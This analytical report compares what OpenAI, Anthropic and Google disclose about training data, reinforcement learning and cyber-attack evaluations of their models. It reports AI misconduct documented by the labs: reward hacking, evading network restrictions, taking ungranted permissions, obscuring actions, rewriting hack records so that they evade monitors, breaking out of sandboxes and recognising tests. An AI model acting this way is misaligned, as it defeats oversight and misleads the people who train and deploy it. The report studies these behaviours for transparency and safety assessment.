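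**Later versions.** OpenAI applies the types and quantities of training data listed on the form to Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Someone comparing versions could therefore find the same seven-page form used for a later model with considerably more security training.

Missing detail about Common Crawl and much of what GPTBot collected is probably unimportant, because the large labs all learn from much the same public web. Detail about private datasets, user sessions, synthetic text and commissioned work matters more, because labs' data is most likely to differ there. OpenAI gives no amounts for these sources and few details about their subjects.

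### Anthropic, Google and xAI

A long report may still contain little about training data. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, with Anthropic's the longest on average.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, has 14 pages on cyber capability and safeguards. It describes the training data in one paragraph of seven sentences. Four are about the company's web crawler, ClaudeBot, and how site owners can block it. The others list public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from models that Anthropic doesn't name. The company gives no amounts.

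Anthropic mentions two ways of cleaning the data, deduplication and classification, but doesn't explain what it classified the data for. A developer could use a classifier to remove exploit code or to find more of it, which would have opposite effects on cyber skill. A later section of the card is titled "Training data review", but its subsections are about conduct in reinforcement learning rather than the text and code used in pre-training.

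Anthropic called this model its strongest yet in cyber capability. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced a successor on 9 November 2026 and reported improvements in coding and reasoning. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* found no meaningful differences between the new system card's training summary and earlier ones. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about an earlier release in June 2026, listed training data and methods as undisclosed.

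Google DeepMind spreads its information over many short entries. Its dated list, *Model cards*, has 28 entries for Gemini models. The newest flagship listed is Gemini 4 Argon, whose card Google updated on 13 October 2026. The cards for the preceding Gemini 3 family often refer readers to another card. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promised more information than earlier cards and expressed the hope that details about the training dataset would help developers. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has headings for the training dataset and data processing, but the text under both only refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

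That reference is enough if Google trained Gemini 3.1 Pro on no new data. If Google did use new data to develop it from the earlier model, the newer card does not describe that data, which an outsider would want to know about when comparing the two models' cyber skill. The same problem could arise with the smaller models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports advances in software engineering and describes the model as based on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

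Google's cut-off dates are also hard to apply to security. A model knows little about events after its knowledge cut-off. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives a cut-off of March 2026 but warns that knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025. It doesn't identify those domains, so a reader can't tell whether the model has read about the software flaws that became public in the fourteen months between those dates.

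The European form should make labs easier to compare because its questions are the same for every lab, but labs don't always answer in the same terms. One question is about the latest date on which the lab collected training data. OpenAI answered 6 August 2026. Google (2026), in its form for the Gemini 3 Pro family, gave a knowledge cut-off of January 2025 and added that it may update models after that date. These answers measure different things, because a lab can keep collecting data for later stages of training after the knowledge cut-off.

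| Document | Named sources | Size | Date | Security content | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, data section of the Astra card | None | None given | None given | None mentioned | A general pipeline, partly to reduce personal information |
| OpenAI, EU form for Astra | Common Crawl, GPTBot, ChatGPT, Codex, and GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 as generators | More than 10 trillion tokens of text | Some data collected as late as 6 August 2026 | None mentioned | Quality, duplicates, safety, personal information, illegal content, sites known for copyright infringement |
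| Anthropic, training section of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | ClaudeBot | None given | Knowledge cut-off June 2026 | None mentioned | Deduplication and classification |
| Google DeepMind, data section of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card | None; refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card | None given | Knowledge cut-off January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, from the EU form | None mentioned | Refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card |

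The table compares only what each document states, so a fuller row doesn't mean a lab used more security data. OpenAI's two rows both describe Astra. Almost everything specific about its data comes from the form the law requires rather than the safety report OpenAI designed itself.

Comparisons over time are even harder for xAI, the company behind Grok. Campsie and colleagues note that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation, so readers have no similarly detailed account of an earlier model to compare it with.

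### How the transparency index scores data

The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford University runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose. Each indicator in the index has a question and a published standard for earning the point. CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, shows how the indicators apply to training data.

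One indicator concerns web crawlers. A developer earns the point by disclosing the crawler's name and how website owners can opt out. The disclosure must include whether the crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which owners list what crawlers should not access. CRFM's sample answer names a crawler and links to opt-out instructions.

Another indicator asks for the five largest sources, by volume, of usage data from the developer's own products. Google scored zero. The answer Stanford CRFM records for Google begins with a general description of a large-scale pre-training dataset. Google used almost the same wording earlier in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* and later in its European form for Gemini 3 Pro.

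CRFM's refusal to give credit for a general description is a sensible way to measure openness, but the two indicators are not equally useful for judging cyber risk. The crawler's name and opt-out rules matter mainly to publishers. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose them, and a reader learns almost nothing from them about either company's cyber models. A ranking of usage data would be more helpful because it could show whether programming sessions were a major source. OpenAI names ChatGPT and Codex on its European form but gives no volumes or ranking, so that answer would probably fall short of CRFM's standard too. Neither indicator covers subject matter, so a developer could earn both points without disclosing how much security material it used.

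## What labs publish about reinforcement learning and reward design

OpenAI and Anthropic have each made a brief claim about where a leading model's cyber skill came from. OpenAI said it directly trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find software flaws. Anthropic said it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability emerged from general progress. If both claims are right, a lab can produce a strong cyber model with or without aiming to, and an outsider would need different facts in each case to forecast the next one. Both labs support their claims only with test results, which measure what a model can do but not how it learned to do it.

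### Direct training at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cyber capability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) also calls it "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities", but doesn't explain what the training consisted of. OpenAI could have used reinforcement learning on tasks like Xiaomi's, with a reward for triggering a known flaw, or fine-tuning on reports by human experts. The purpose may well have been defensive, since a developer has to find a flaw before fixing it.

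OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, doesn't mention this training. However, its scores allow a rough check of whether direct training in finding flaws was the main reason for the model's progress. If it was, the largest gains should appear on tests of that skill.

| Test | Main skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Finding and exploiting flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
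| Irregular's vulnerability challenges | Finding flaws and developing exploits | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular's network challenges | Carrying out common attacks on a network | 68% | 86% |
| OpenAI's Cyber Range | Completing a whole operation in a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

The largest gains were in long operations. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, tested the two models with different software, so the three-point drop on its vulnerability challenges may not reflect a real decline. CVE-Bench also left little room for improvement. Even so, the pattern looks more like general progress on long tasks than the result of practice at finding flaws. The direct training may have been a small part of all the training, or it may have taught something that these tests don't measure separately.

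The two documents also differ on capture-the-flag challenges. In the announcement, OpenAI reports a rise from 67.4% to 77.6%, but in the card it reports no material change on professional-level challenges, each of which the model could attempt up to twelve times. Both could be true if the announcement's figure reflects single attempts, because reinforcement learning often makes a model more reliable on challenges that it could already solve occasionally. OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement how it calculated the figure.

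Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) had linked jumps in capability to the general improvement of the company's models. OpenAI has therefore given different explanations for two consecutive models in the series, without saying how much each factor contributed.

### General progress at Anthropic

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first limited access to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), a technical post published that day, says, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." It attributes them to improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and argues that the same changes that make a model better at repairing flaws also make it better at exploiting them.

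The test results published with this statement compare Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. On a collection of about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6's best result was a single crash of middling severity.

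These results show that the skill grew quickly, but not why, and they raise a difficulty for Anthropic's explanation. The company had written a month earlier that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. If the same general improvements raise all of these skills, it isn't clear why exploitation lagged so far behind and then caught up within one generation. One possible explanation is that an exploit requires many steps to succeed in a row, so modest gains at each step can produce a large gain overall. For a twenty-step task, raising the success rate of each step from 80% to 95% would raise the chance of finishing from about 1% to 36%.

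The word "explicitly" matters too, because the statement rules out a training programme aimed at building exploits but leaves room for some security exercises among the general programming tasks, or for bug-finding practice that Anthropic regarded as defensive. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, omits the word and makes a stronger claim than Anthropic did, reporting that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks.

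### Models that Anthropic held back

Later Anthropic models provide a partial test, because the company reported trying to limit their cyber skill. While training Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly after Mythos Preview, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning it tried to lower cyber skill more than other abilities, according to a company post quoted by ITPro.

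The quoted sentence doesn't include a method or a result. Anthropic could have removed security writing from the training data, which would leave the model with less knowledge. It could have removed security tasks, which would leave the model with less practice. Or it could have penalised the model for offensive work, which might leave it able but unwilling. An outsider would worry most about the last method, because a user who overcame the unwillingness could use the model's full skill.

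thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model's cyber ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, although its overall capabilities were ahead. That is what one would expect if the reduction worked. It is also what one might see if an ordinary upgrade happened to help little with security. Only a comparison with a version trained without the reduction could separate the two.

Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 rather than trying to reduce their cyber skill, Quartz (2026) reported. In the Opus 5 system card of July 2026, Anthropic describes the model as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and concludes that any cyber skill "likely" reflects general gains. The word "likely" suggests that the company inferred this without running an experiment to settle it.

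Press reports differ on which cyber tasks Anthropic left out of training. SecurityWeek refers to offensive tasks, which would leave room for training in defence. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic left out all cybersecurity tasks, but also lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. Readers can't check the claim or tell which tasks count as cyber.

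If the claim is accurate, Opus 5 is the best public evidence that general training can produce cyber skill. In tests on open-source software, it found flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos 5, a stronger cyber model released in June. But it built working exploits in only 4 challenges, to Mythos 5's 13, according to Quartz.

So finding flaws seems to come largely with general ability, while exploiting them requires something more. Anthropic's general tests don't measure this extra ability, because Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on many of them. It could come from security training, greater size, or some other difference between the two models. This limits how far Opus 5 can support Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, whose most surprising advance was in exploitation.

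### How Anthropic reviews environments and watches training

General progress also doesn't fully describe how Mythos Preview was trained, because the model sometimes cheated during training. The fullest account of this cheating is in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the model. The report covers the risk that the model would act harmfully on its own initiative and excludes deliberate misuse, so it has much more detail on the model's conduct than on its skill.

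Before training, Anthropic reviews its RL environments for opportunities to hack the reward and for mismatches between the instructions and the behaviour that is rewarded. The company found and fixed numerous problems through these reviews. It hasn't measured how effective they are, and it acknowledges that some faulty environments they missed were used in training.

In a separate review, Anthropic looked for environments that might encourage power-seeking. The criteria were whether a task pushed the model to pursue goals in the wider world, and whether gaining resources or influence would help the model score well. Anthropic found no environment that scored highly on them.

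Automated monitors examined the model's attempts during training. They recorded familiar reward hacking, and cases where the model responded to an obstacle by gaining permissions within the environment that nobody had granted it. Anthropic saw no clear case of a deceptive or highly surprising action that wasn't roughly aimed at solving the task, and no sign of unexpected coherent goals. That wording does not rule out deception aimed at solving a task, and the company reports that earlier versions of the model had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing.

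The company then tested the monitoring on known examples of bad behaviour. Some came from datasets that cause "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow fault leads to much broader misconduct. The monitoring flagged all of these datasets and about 90% of the reward hacks. The hacks it missed included attempts that completed only the graded part of a task, confident wrong answers that an automated grader marked as correct, and a hack that the instructions had described as acceptable. Anthropic sometimes gives such permission deliberately, in a technique called inoculation prompting, so that a model doesn't learn to associate a shortcut with wrongdoing.

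Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite records of hacks to make them harder to detect. After one rewrite, the monitor still rated every hack a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds and could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks avoided that rating. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard for the monitor, because it doesn't train its models directly against these monitors. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that the tests had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

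Anthropic's 90% figure is the share of hacks that its monitoring flagged often enough for staff to treat them as severe. It differs from the detection rate *d* in the earlier worked example of penalties, which was the chance that a detector would catch a single shortcut and subtract a penalty. If flagging one attempt in twenty were enough, a hack could count as detected while the other nineteen attempts kept their reward. Anthropic doesn't say how often a hack had to be flagged.

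Anthropic also disclosed a serious error. In about 8% of training episodes, the reward program had access to the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write whatever earns a high score, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The error affected tasks involving computer screens, office work and some science and mathematics. It also affected the training of two earlier models. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's behaviour.

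After staff noticed troubling behaviour from the model in early internal use, Anthropic added "several" environments that tempt the model to escalate its privileges, destroy data or exceed its assignment, and penalise it for doing so. Some start with the misconduct already under way, so that the model learns to admit it and avoid making things worse.

The reward in these environments depends only on avoiding the misconduct, not on finishing the task. In the earlier formula, the penalty λ had to exceed (*s* − *h*)/*d* because shortcuts succeeded more often than honest work. When success earns no reward, *s* and *h* drop out, and any penalty favours restraint provided the detector sometimes works. The weakness is that ordinary tasks still reward success, so the model has to carry over its restraint to environments where cheating might increase its reward.

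This detail lets readers follow Anthropic's reasoning about conduct, including its mistakes. It also shows the limits of a training record. Anthropic had the complete record and monitoring results, but conceded that it had not understood the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. It had seen loosely similar reward hacking in training but could not tell how that would carry over to real use. An outsider with the same record would probably not have judged the risk any better.

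### Could cheating have taught the model to hack?

Some observers think that reward hacking also made Mythos Preview a better hacker. In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, uberdavid argues that Anthropic was using a huge amount of reinforcement learning to improve Claude's programming. Every leak or flaw in the scoring would have given the model practice at reasoning like an attacker, and a reward when it succeeded. On this view, Anthropic didn't need security exercises because its programming environments accidentally served the same purpose.

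uberdavid is a newsletter writer with no inside information about the training, but Anthropic's own documents support part of the argument. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reports that in about 0.01% of training episodes the model got round network restrictions and downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. The company also accepts that some behaviour of this kind led to successful reward hacks. In these episodes the model reached the internet from a training environment that was meant to restrict its access, which is different from breaking into Anthropic's own systems.

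A rate of 0.01% can still mean many successes, but readers can't calculate the total without the number of episodes. It would mean 1,000 successes in a run of 10 million episodes and 10,000 in a run of 100 million. The CTF-Dojo experiment produced a noticeable improvement with only 486 successful attempts, although it used a much weaker model and a different training method.

A rare success can also influence training more than its share of attempts suggests. Suppose that Anthropic, like Xiaomi, compared attempts in groups of 16, so that a run of 100 million attempts contained 6.25 million groups. If each of the 10,000 successful shortcuts fell in a different group, they would affect 0.16% of groups, sixteen times their share of attempts. On a task that no honest attempt solved, the shortcut would provide the only training signal in its group. These figures are invented and Anthropic's method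 may differ, but the example shows that the rate of successful shortcuts isn't enough to judge their influence on training.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect on skill was large. A strong programmer already has most of the skills an attacker needs, so general progress alone might explain the results. Training environments also offer a narrow range of targets. If the same trick worked thousands of times, the rewards would have made the model more likely to use it without teaching it much about browsers or operating systems. The hypothesis holds only if the successful tricks varied. They might have, since Anthropic fixes the faults it discovers and the model would then have to find new ones. But the published rate combines much of the training run, so it hides any trend.

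Opus 5 provides a further reason for doubt. Anthropic found that it tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses during internal use, a rate comparable to that of Mythos 5, yet it was far worse than Mythos 5 at building exploits. Models that try to evade controls at similar rates can evidently differ widely in their ability to exploit software. However, this rate comes from use of the finished models and may not reflect how often they cheated in training.

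A model's tendency to take shortcuts also doesn't show what kind of training it had. GPT-5.3-Codex, which was trained directly to find flaws, reached its goal in two of OpenAI's simulated networks through weaknesses in the test set-up that OpenAI had overlooked.

On balance, the hypothesis explains the model's conduct better than its skill. Anthropic's records show that the model earned rewards for getting around obstacles, and the company observed similar conduct in real use. Nothing published connects those rewards to the ability to attack a browser. Cheating may still have contributed to that ability, and more than one of the explanations could be true. The table shows what four undisclosed facts would look like if each explanation were mainly right.

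| Undisclosed fact | Direct security training | General progress | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tasks in reinforcement learning | Many, including exploit building | Few or none | Few or none |
| Cyber scores of versions saved during training | Rise once security tasks enter the mix | Rise in step with programming scores | Rise after the model starts getting round controls |
| Rewarded cases of getting round controls | Number makes little difference | Few, or many of the same kind | Many, of different kinds |
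| A second training run with one ingredient removed | Skill falls without the security tasks | Skill survives the removal of security tasks and faulty environments | Skill falls once the lab has repaired the faulty environments |

The second training run would give the clearest answer, but repeating the training of a leading model would be extremely expensive. Scoring saved versions would cost much less. Anthropic already evaluates several versions of each model during training, so it may only need to publish the results.

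### Safety training gets the fuller description

OpenAI's reports give more detail about how the company restrains its models than about how it made them skilled. For example, the GPT-5.3-Codex card describes how OpenAI's programming models sometimes destroyed data when they came across a user's changes. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. It then built a new test to measure the effect. But the card contains nothing about how the model learned to find vulnerabilities.

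OpenAI also explains its cyber safety training in some depth. It sorts requests into three categories:

- Low-risk dual-use requests are mainly educational or legitimate but could help an attacker. The model helps with these in full.
- High-risk dual-use requests involve work such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning. The model gives as much help as it can without the dangerous details.
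- Harmful actions include stealing credentials or destroying data on somebody else's system. The model refuses or tries to de-escalate.

OpenAI tested this training on a mix of real and synthetic conversations that did not overlap with the training set. OpenAI doesn't give the number of training examples or the rewards and penalties used. The description is more detailed than the one sentence about vulnerability training, but it isn't detailed enough for anyone to reproduce the result.

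The Astra card follows the same pattern. Besides a general paragraph on reinforcement learning, it reports that OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users its systems flag as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also trained the model against an automated attacker to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads. Resistance in one test rose from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79% for Astra. The card even lists the subjects covered by the safety training for teenage users.

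In the card's opening summary, OpenAI credits part of Astra's better alignment to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning". This may be one of the most useful training facts in the summary, because grading determines whether a model is rewarded for cheating. But the summary doesn't explain whether OpenAI raised penalties, improved detection or stopped rewarding something it had previously rewarded, and each would give a different reason to expect the improvement to last.

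In the Opus 5 card's section on training, Anthropic states the aim of the later stages in one sentence, which is to make the model behave in line with the company's published statement of values. Anthropic describes the environments, monitoring and penalties for Mythos Preview in the *Alignment Risk Update*. That document also concerns conduct, and the security tasks that Anthropic added discourage the model from breaking rules.

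This imbalance is understandable. A lab has to justify its safeguards before it releases a High or Critical model, and refusal training is part of that justification. The methods that make a model skilled are commercially valuable, and some might help an attacker train another model. But neither concern rules out publishing broad figures, as Xiaomi did.

The imbalance affects which risks outsiders can judge. An account of refusal training helps them estimate how well the product resists misuse. They can learn little from it about how much skill a user could still access after getting past the refusals, and less about what the model might do when no user has asked for anything harmful.

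### Figures missing from the reports

The GPT-5.3-Codex card, the training sections of the Astra and Opus 5 cards, and Anthropic's account of monitoring Mythos Preview's training all omit the following:

- the number of security environments, and their share of all training tasks or computing
- how those environments divide between finding flaws, triggering crashes, building exploits, running whole operations and defending systems
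- how often the model solved security tasks at the start and end of training
- what earned a reward in those tasks, including any credit for partial progress, speed or avoiding detection
- the size of the penalties for cheating or exceeding permissions, and the chance that a single violation incurred one
- the total number of training episodes, and how the rate of cheating changed over time
- whether the lab reversed the effects of rewarded cheating that it discovered later, or only repaired the environment
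- how cyber skill changed when the lab left out a particular kind of training.

Some of this may exist in versions that the public can't see. Anthropic marks four redactions in its account of training monitoring. Two are in its description of how it reviews environments, one follows its disclosure of the chain-of-thought error, and one follows its assurance that it did not train on close copies of its alignment tests. It says it made all four to protect intellectual property, although elsewhere in the document it recognises the risk of misuse as a separate reason to redact. Anthropic's internal reviewers and some external ones can read the missing text, and the company asks both groups to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

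## What labs publish about cyber-attack tests

OpenAI and Anthropic tell readers much more about how they tested their models' hacking skills than about how the models acquired them. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes six automated cyber tests, its own trials on real software and a round of outside testing. For most of these, it explains what the model was given and what counted as success. Readers still need to check how each score is calculated, because a model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts can also score 76%.

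### Three kinds of test

Most automated tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program can mark. Cyber benchmarks usually use known software flaws, so testers can be sure each task has a solution and can give every model the same tasks. The model often starts with help that an attacker looking for new flaws wouldn't have, such as a description of the flaw.

A simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that one range at the UK's AI Security Institute imitates a 32-step break-in at a company, and that the institute's ranges don't yet include all the defences of a real network. Success on a range is therefore stronger evidence that a model can plan an attack than that it can beat an alert security team.

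In expert-supervised trials, specialists give a model real, up-to-date software and check what it produces. These trials come closest to what OpenAI's Critical threshold describes. Each can take days, so a lab can cover only a few targets.

OpenAI's own tests of Astra cover known flaws and real software, but the card includes no test by the company on a simulated network. In February 2026, OpenAI had reported GPT-5.3-Codex's performance in a cyber range with 15 scenarios. For Astra, the evidence about long operations comes from Irregular, an outside testing company.

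### Astra's benchmark scores

Two of the tests use flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. ExploitBench uses 41 publicly known flaws. For each one, the model receives the faulty source code, a short description and the fix, and has to build an attack. A grading program awards up to 16 progress flags, the last for arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any commands on the target. Astra scored 100%.

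OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated this score, so it built a second set, Internal Port, from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cut-off. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that the set contains 20 flaws and rates them all as high in severity. Astra achieved code execution in 31.5% of its attempts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Astra also found and used two zero-days during the attempts.

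ExploitGym is much larger, with 869 challenges. Of these, 502 involve flaws in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into code execution on a separate machine, with no credit for partial progress. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score as 42.4%.

SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without its source code. In Sandbox Bench, the model has to find and exploit flaws in software similar to what OpenAI uses as a first barrier around its own AI systems. All but one of those flaws were zero-days.

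| Test | Tasks | What counted as success | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known V8 flaws | Average share of 16 progress flags reached over five attempts | 100% |
| Internal Port | 20 recent V8 flaws | Code execution, as a share of attempts | 31.5% |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws | Code execution through the intended flaw | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs | Completing all six objectives in at least one of four attempts | 99.2% |
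| Sandbox Bench | 22 challenges, nearly all with zero-days | Recovering a hidden flag | 45.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scored 68.7% on SRE-Bench and solved one Sandbox Bench challenge, while Astra solved ten. Astra clearly improved on both tests, but the sample sizes limit how precisely readers can measure its ability. If the 22 Sandbox Bench challenges were a random sample of similar software, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 65%. The results also varied by type of software. Astra solved four of the five challenges involving runtimes (the software in which other programs run), five of the fourteen involving programs that read files, and one of the three involving filters on outgoing network traffic.

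SRE-Bench has a less obvious problem of the same kind. Its 262 compiled programs are versions of only 19 originals, which the developers wrote privately to avoid contamination. Versions of the same program probably resemble one another, so a model that understands one will find the others easier to analyse. The test shows that Astra is very good at analysing those 19 programs, but it covers less variety than a test of 262 unrelated programs would.

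In ExploitGym, an AI judge checks whether the attack used the intended flaw. If the model breaks in through a different flaw or a shortcut, the attempt counts as a failure. This rule makes sense for testing one specific skill, and it discourages reward hacking. But a real attacker could use any flaw that works, so the score may understate what the model could achieve.

Changes in scoring also make it risky to compare the Astra card with earlier ones. OpenAI adjusted its scoring of ExploitBench after the GPT-5.6 Sol card, which slightly raised the results. On SEC-Bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in the JavaScript engines of two browsers, OpenAI found that the public grading program, which it had used for GPT-5.6 Sol, couldn't reliably identify which flaw a model had triggered. For Astra, it added an AI agent that checks the cause of each result, and it reported the improvement to the test's maintainer.

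### How repeated attempts raise a score

Several of these scores give credit for the best of several attempts. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts has about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.7⁴), and about a 97% chance in ten.

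That calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model has a 60% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the others. Its average is still 30%, but its best-of-four score is only about 49%. If it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its score stays at 30% however many attempts it gets. An outsider who knows only one of the two scores therefore can't work out the other.

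Best-of-four scoring can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. On SRE-Bench, Astra scored 99.2% and its predecessor scored 68.7%. If all the tasks were equally hard, those scores would correspond to success rates of about 70% and 25% per attempt, making Astra nearly three times as reliable. OpenAI also reports single-attempt results for SRE-Bench, so readers don't have to estimate them.

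ExploitBench pools the progress from all five attempts instead of counting only the best one. If one attempt earns five flags and another earns three different ones, the model gets credit for eight. A single attempt that reaches code execution earns all 16 flags. Astra's perfect score therefore means it achieved code execution at least once on each of the 41 flaws, but not necessarily on every attempt. A model with a 50% success rate per attempt on every flaw would have a 27% chance of a perfect score. At 40% the chance falls to about 4%, so Astra's average success rate per attempt was probably above 40%.

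This complicates the comparison between Astra's 100% on ExploitBench and its 31.5% on the newer V8 flaws, which is a rate per attempt. If Astra had five attempts at each of the newer flaws and was scored on the best one, it would score between 31.5% and 85%, depending on how evenly its successes were spread across the flaws. A large part of the apparent drop could therefore come from the scoring. The rest could reflect memory of the older flaws, harder tasks or chance.

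The best-of-several score matters more when an attacker can practise on a private copy of the software, and the single-attempt rate matters more when a failed attack would alert the defenders. The two can differ a lot for the same model. In Irregular's test of long operations, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

### What counts as a successful attack

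The definition of success can change a score even more than the number of attempts can. *Firefox 147*, part of an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a test in which Anthropic's models tried to exploit flaws in that version of the browser. Mythos Preview at least partly succeeded in 84% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 15.2%.

Anthropic also reported results without the two easiest flaws. Mythos Preview then succeeded at least partially in 85.2% of attempts but achieved full code execution in only 4.4%. Opus 4.6's rate of at least partial success fell to 7.6%, and nearly all of those successes were partial. Readers could conclude that Mythos Preview almost always makes progress against Firefox or that it rarely takes control, depending on which figure they see.

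Both conclusions are correct, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the figures behind them. If the 181 working Firefox exploits it announced for Mythos Preview came from this test, most of them probably relied on the two easiest flaws. The model was still far ahead of Opus 4.6, but its skill at exploitation may have been narrower than the total suggested.

### Trials on a browser and an operating system

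OpenAI's expert-led trials were closer to real attacks. The company gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and common research tools, and asked it to find and exploit previously unknown flaws. Astra could use the web and up to 64 subagents, which are additional AI agents that work on parts of the task. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

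Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version it had attacked lacked some of the security protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack let a web page run commands on the computer that opened it.

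In the operating system trial, Astra again found several previously unknown flaws. Within 12 hours it had built an attack that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers of both products and withheld the products' names and the technical details because some systems might not yet have the fixes.

These are the card's most informative results about whether Astra can attack real software without help, but they don't include the cost. If all 64 subagents worked throughout the 41-hour browser trial, they put in more than 2,600 agent-hours, equivalent to one agent working continuously for over three months. The real figure may be far lower, but a small criminal group would want to know it, as would anyone estimating how many groups could afford such an attack.

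OpenAI also says that its experts supervised "several" trials, but describes only the browser and operating system results, both successes. It doesn't say how many other products the experts tried or whether Astra failed against them. Two successes prove that such attacks are possible, but two in twenty trials would suggest that much less other software is at risk than two in two.

### Tests for attacks that nobody requested

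Both labs also test propensity. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added a honeypot to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, a decoy system that the model could attack instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the decoy in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI later applied a version of this test to GPT-6 Cyber, which is Astra with further training in security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model left the decoy alone in 99.93% of tests, and in all of them when it also received safety instructions. Without those instructions, it failed about one test in 1,400. A company that runs millions of agent tasks would still have to plan for failures at that rate, although few ordinary tasks are as likely to cause them as the test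 is.

Anthropic ran more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to restrict what a model can reach. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

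The improvement is large in both companies' tests, but part of it may come from the models getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than any other recent Claude model to say it suspected it was being tested, and conceded that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's November 2026 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

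### How the labs' test reports compare

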